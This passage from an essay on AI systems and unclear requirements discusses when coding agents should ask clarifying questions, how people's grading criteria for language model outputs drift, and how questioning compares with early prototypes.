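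People can usually answer questions about what they have seen. Someone who reports a fault can share the error message, but is unlikely to know in what order the program's internal components run. Error messages also seemed to help the agent most, perhaps because they often show where the program failed. This ranking of what helps is uncertain because it puts steps for reproducing a fault above a description of the correct behaviour, whereas *RealSWE* found that the description helped and the steps did not.

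The agents in *Ambig-SWE* also differed in what they did before asking. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. The best time to ask may therefore be after the agent has read the existing material but before it has changed anything.

A question can also give an agent information that doesn't help it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers reveals a preference, but only asking about an arrival deadline can settle the choice. The paper defines the value of a question as the expected result if the agent asks, minus the expected result if it continues without asking. This value changes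 as the agent improves, because a better agent may make better use of the answer or may no longer need it.

By the same test, the makers of the health-care algorithm needed to ask about differences in cost more than about the meaning of "need".

### Standards that change when people see results

Here too, every task had a right answer from the start, whereas real users may not have one until they see what a system does. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models write tests for a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants chose criteria, such as "no hashtags", and graded outputs as good or bad.

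Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added new ones when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of, and reinterpreted old ones. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns.

Another criterion was ambiguous. Everyone wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but for the tweet tag "#Nike", one participant wanted no entry, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The first participant worked out this preference only after grading several outputs. A third said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

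Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and argue that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would help, because the criteria depended on what the model produced. If they are right, even the best questions at the start of a project could not settle all the criteria.

The study is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Its nine participants spent at most 40 minutes on the task, and most of them used the researchers' version unchanged. People have less reason to hold firm views about somebody else's tweets than about their own product. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may be much surer of its purpose, even if it is unsure how to measure sickness.

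The changes also differed in kind. Noticing a new type of mistake improves the criteria by supplying a missing requirement. Relaxing a rule because the model keeps breaking it may be a sensible correction, or it may just lower the standard to whatever the system can do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to the particular examples they saw.

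Grading the same examples again can show whether the graders' standard has changed. Suppose a team approves 30 of 50 outputs in March, changes the system, and approves 40 of 50 new ones in May. If the team also regrades the March outputs in May and approves 38 of them, most of the apparent improvement comes from more lenient grading. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), a paper on systems that generate research ideas, recommends repeating some items in every round for this reason, and checking whether an improvement lasts over several rounds.

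### Questions or an early prototype

If people learn what they want by looking at results, a team might do better to build a rough version and show it to them. The old claim about late fixes does not favour either early prototypes or thorough requirements analysis. It had pushed the industry towards both, according to a 2001 article by Boehm and Victor Basili that Menzies and colleagues quote.

None of these studies directly compares early and late clarification. The closest evidence is a small difference among Shankar's participants. Two of the nine graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. One said that grading had revealed rules that were not in the instructions. Some who had started with criteria regretted it, and one said "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". But one of the two who had graded first still revised the criteria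 later.

A fair comparison would give similar teams the same vague request and the same number of hours. Half the teams would spend the time questioning the customer, and the other half building a prototype. People who knew the customer's purpose, but not which team had built what, would then judge the finished systems. The result would probably depend on whether the customer could already say what the request left out. Someone who knows that customers must be able to reach a person can say so if asked, without seeing a prototype. But the manager who rejected a written risk analysis without knowing what would have been right needed to see alternatives.

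A tool can also combine the two methods. Fang and colleagues mention an earlier tool, TiCoder, which uses tests to help users clarify what they mean. For the request to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list, a tool could show the user both possible results and ask which is right, so the user does not have to spot the ambiguity or describe the rule.

AI models make this kind of prototype quick to make, because they can produce a dozen sample outputs during the meeting where a team asks its questions, whereas participants in the Dutch contractor's workshops had only an unclear document to discuss. But samples only reveal what a viewer can judge. A doctor shown a list of patients ranked by predicted cost would have seen many who were seriously ill, but not the sicker patients further down. Samples of old posts also could not have shown how publishers would adapt to Facebook's new ranking.
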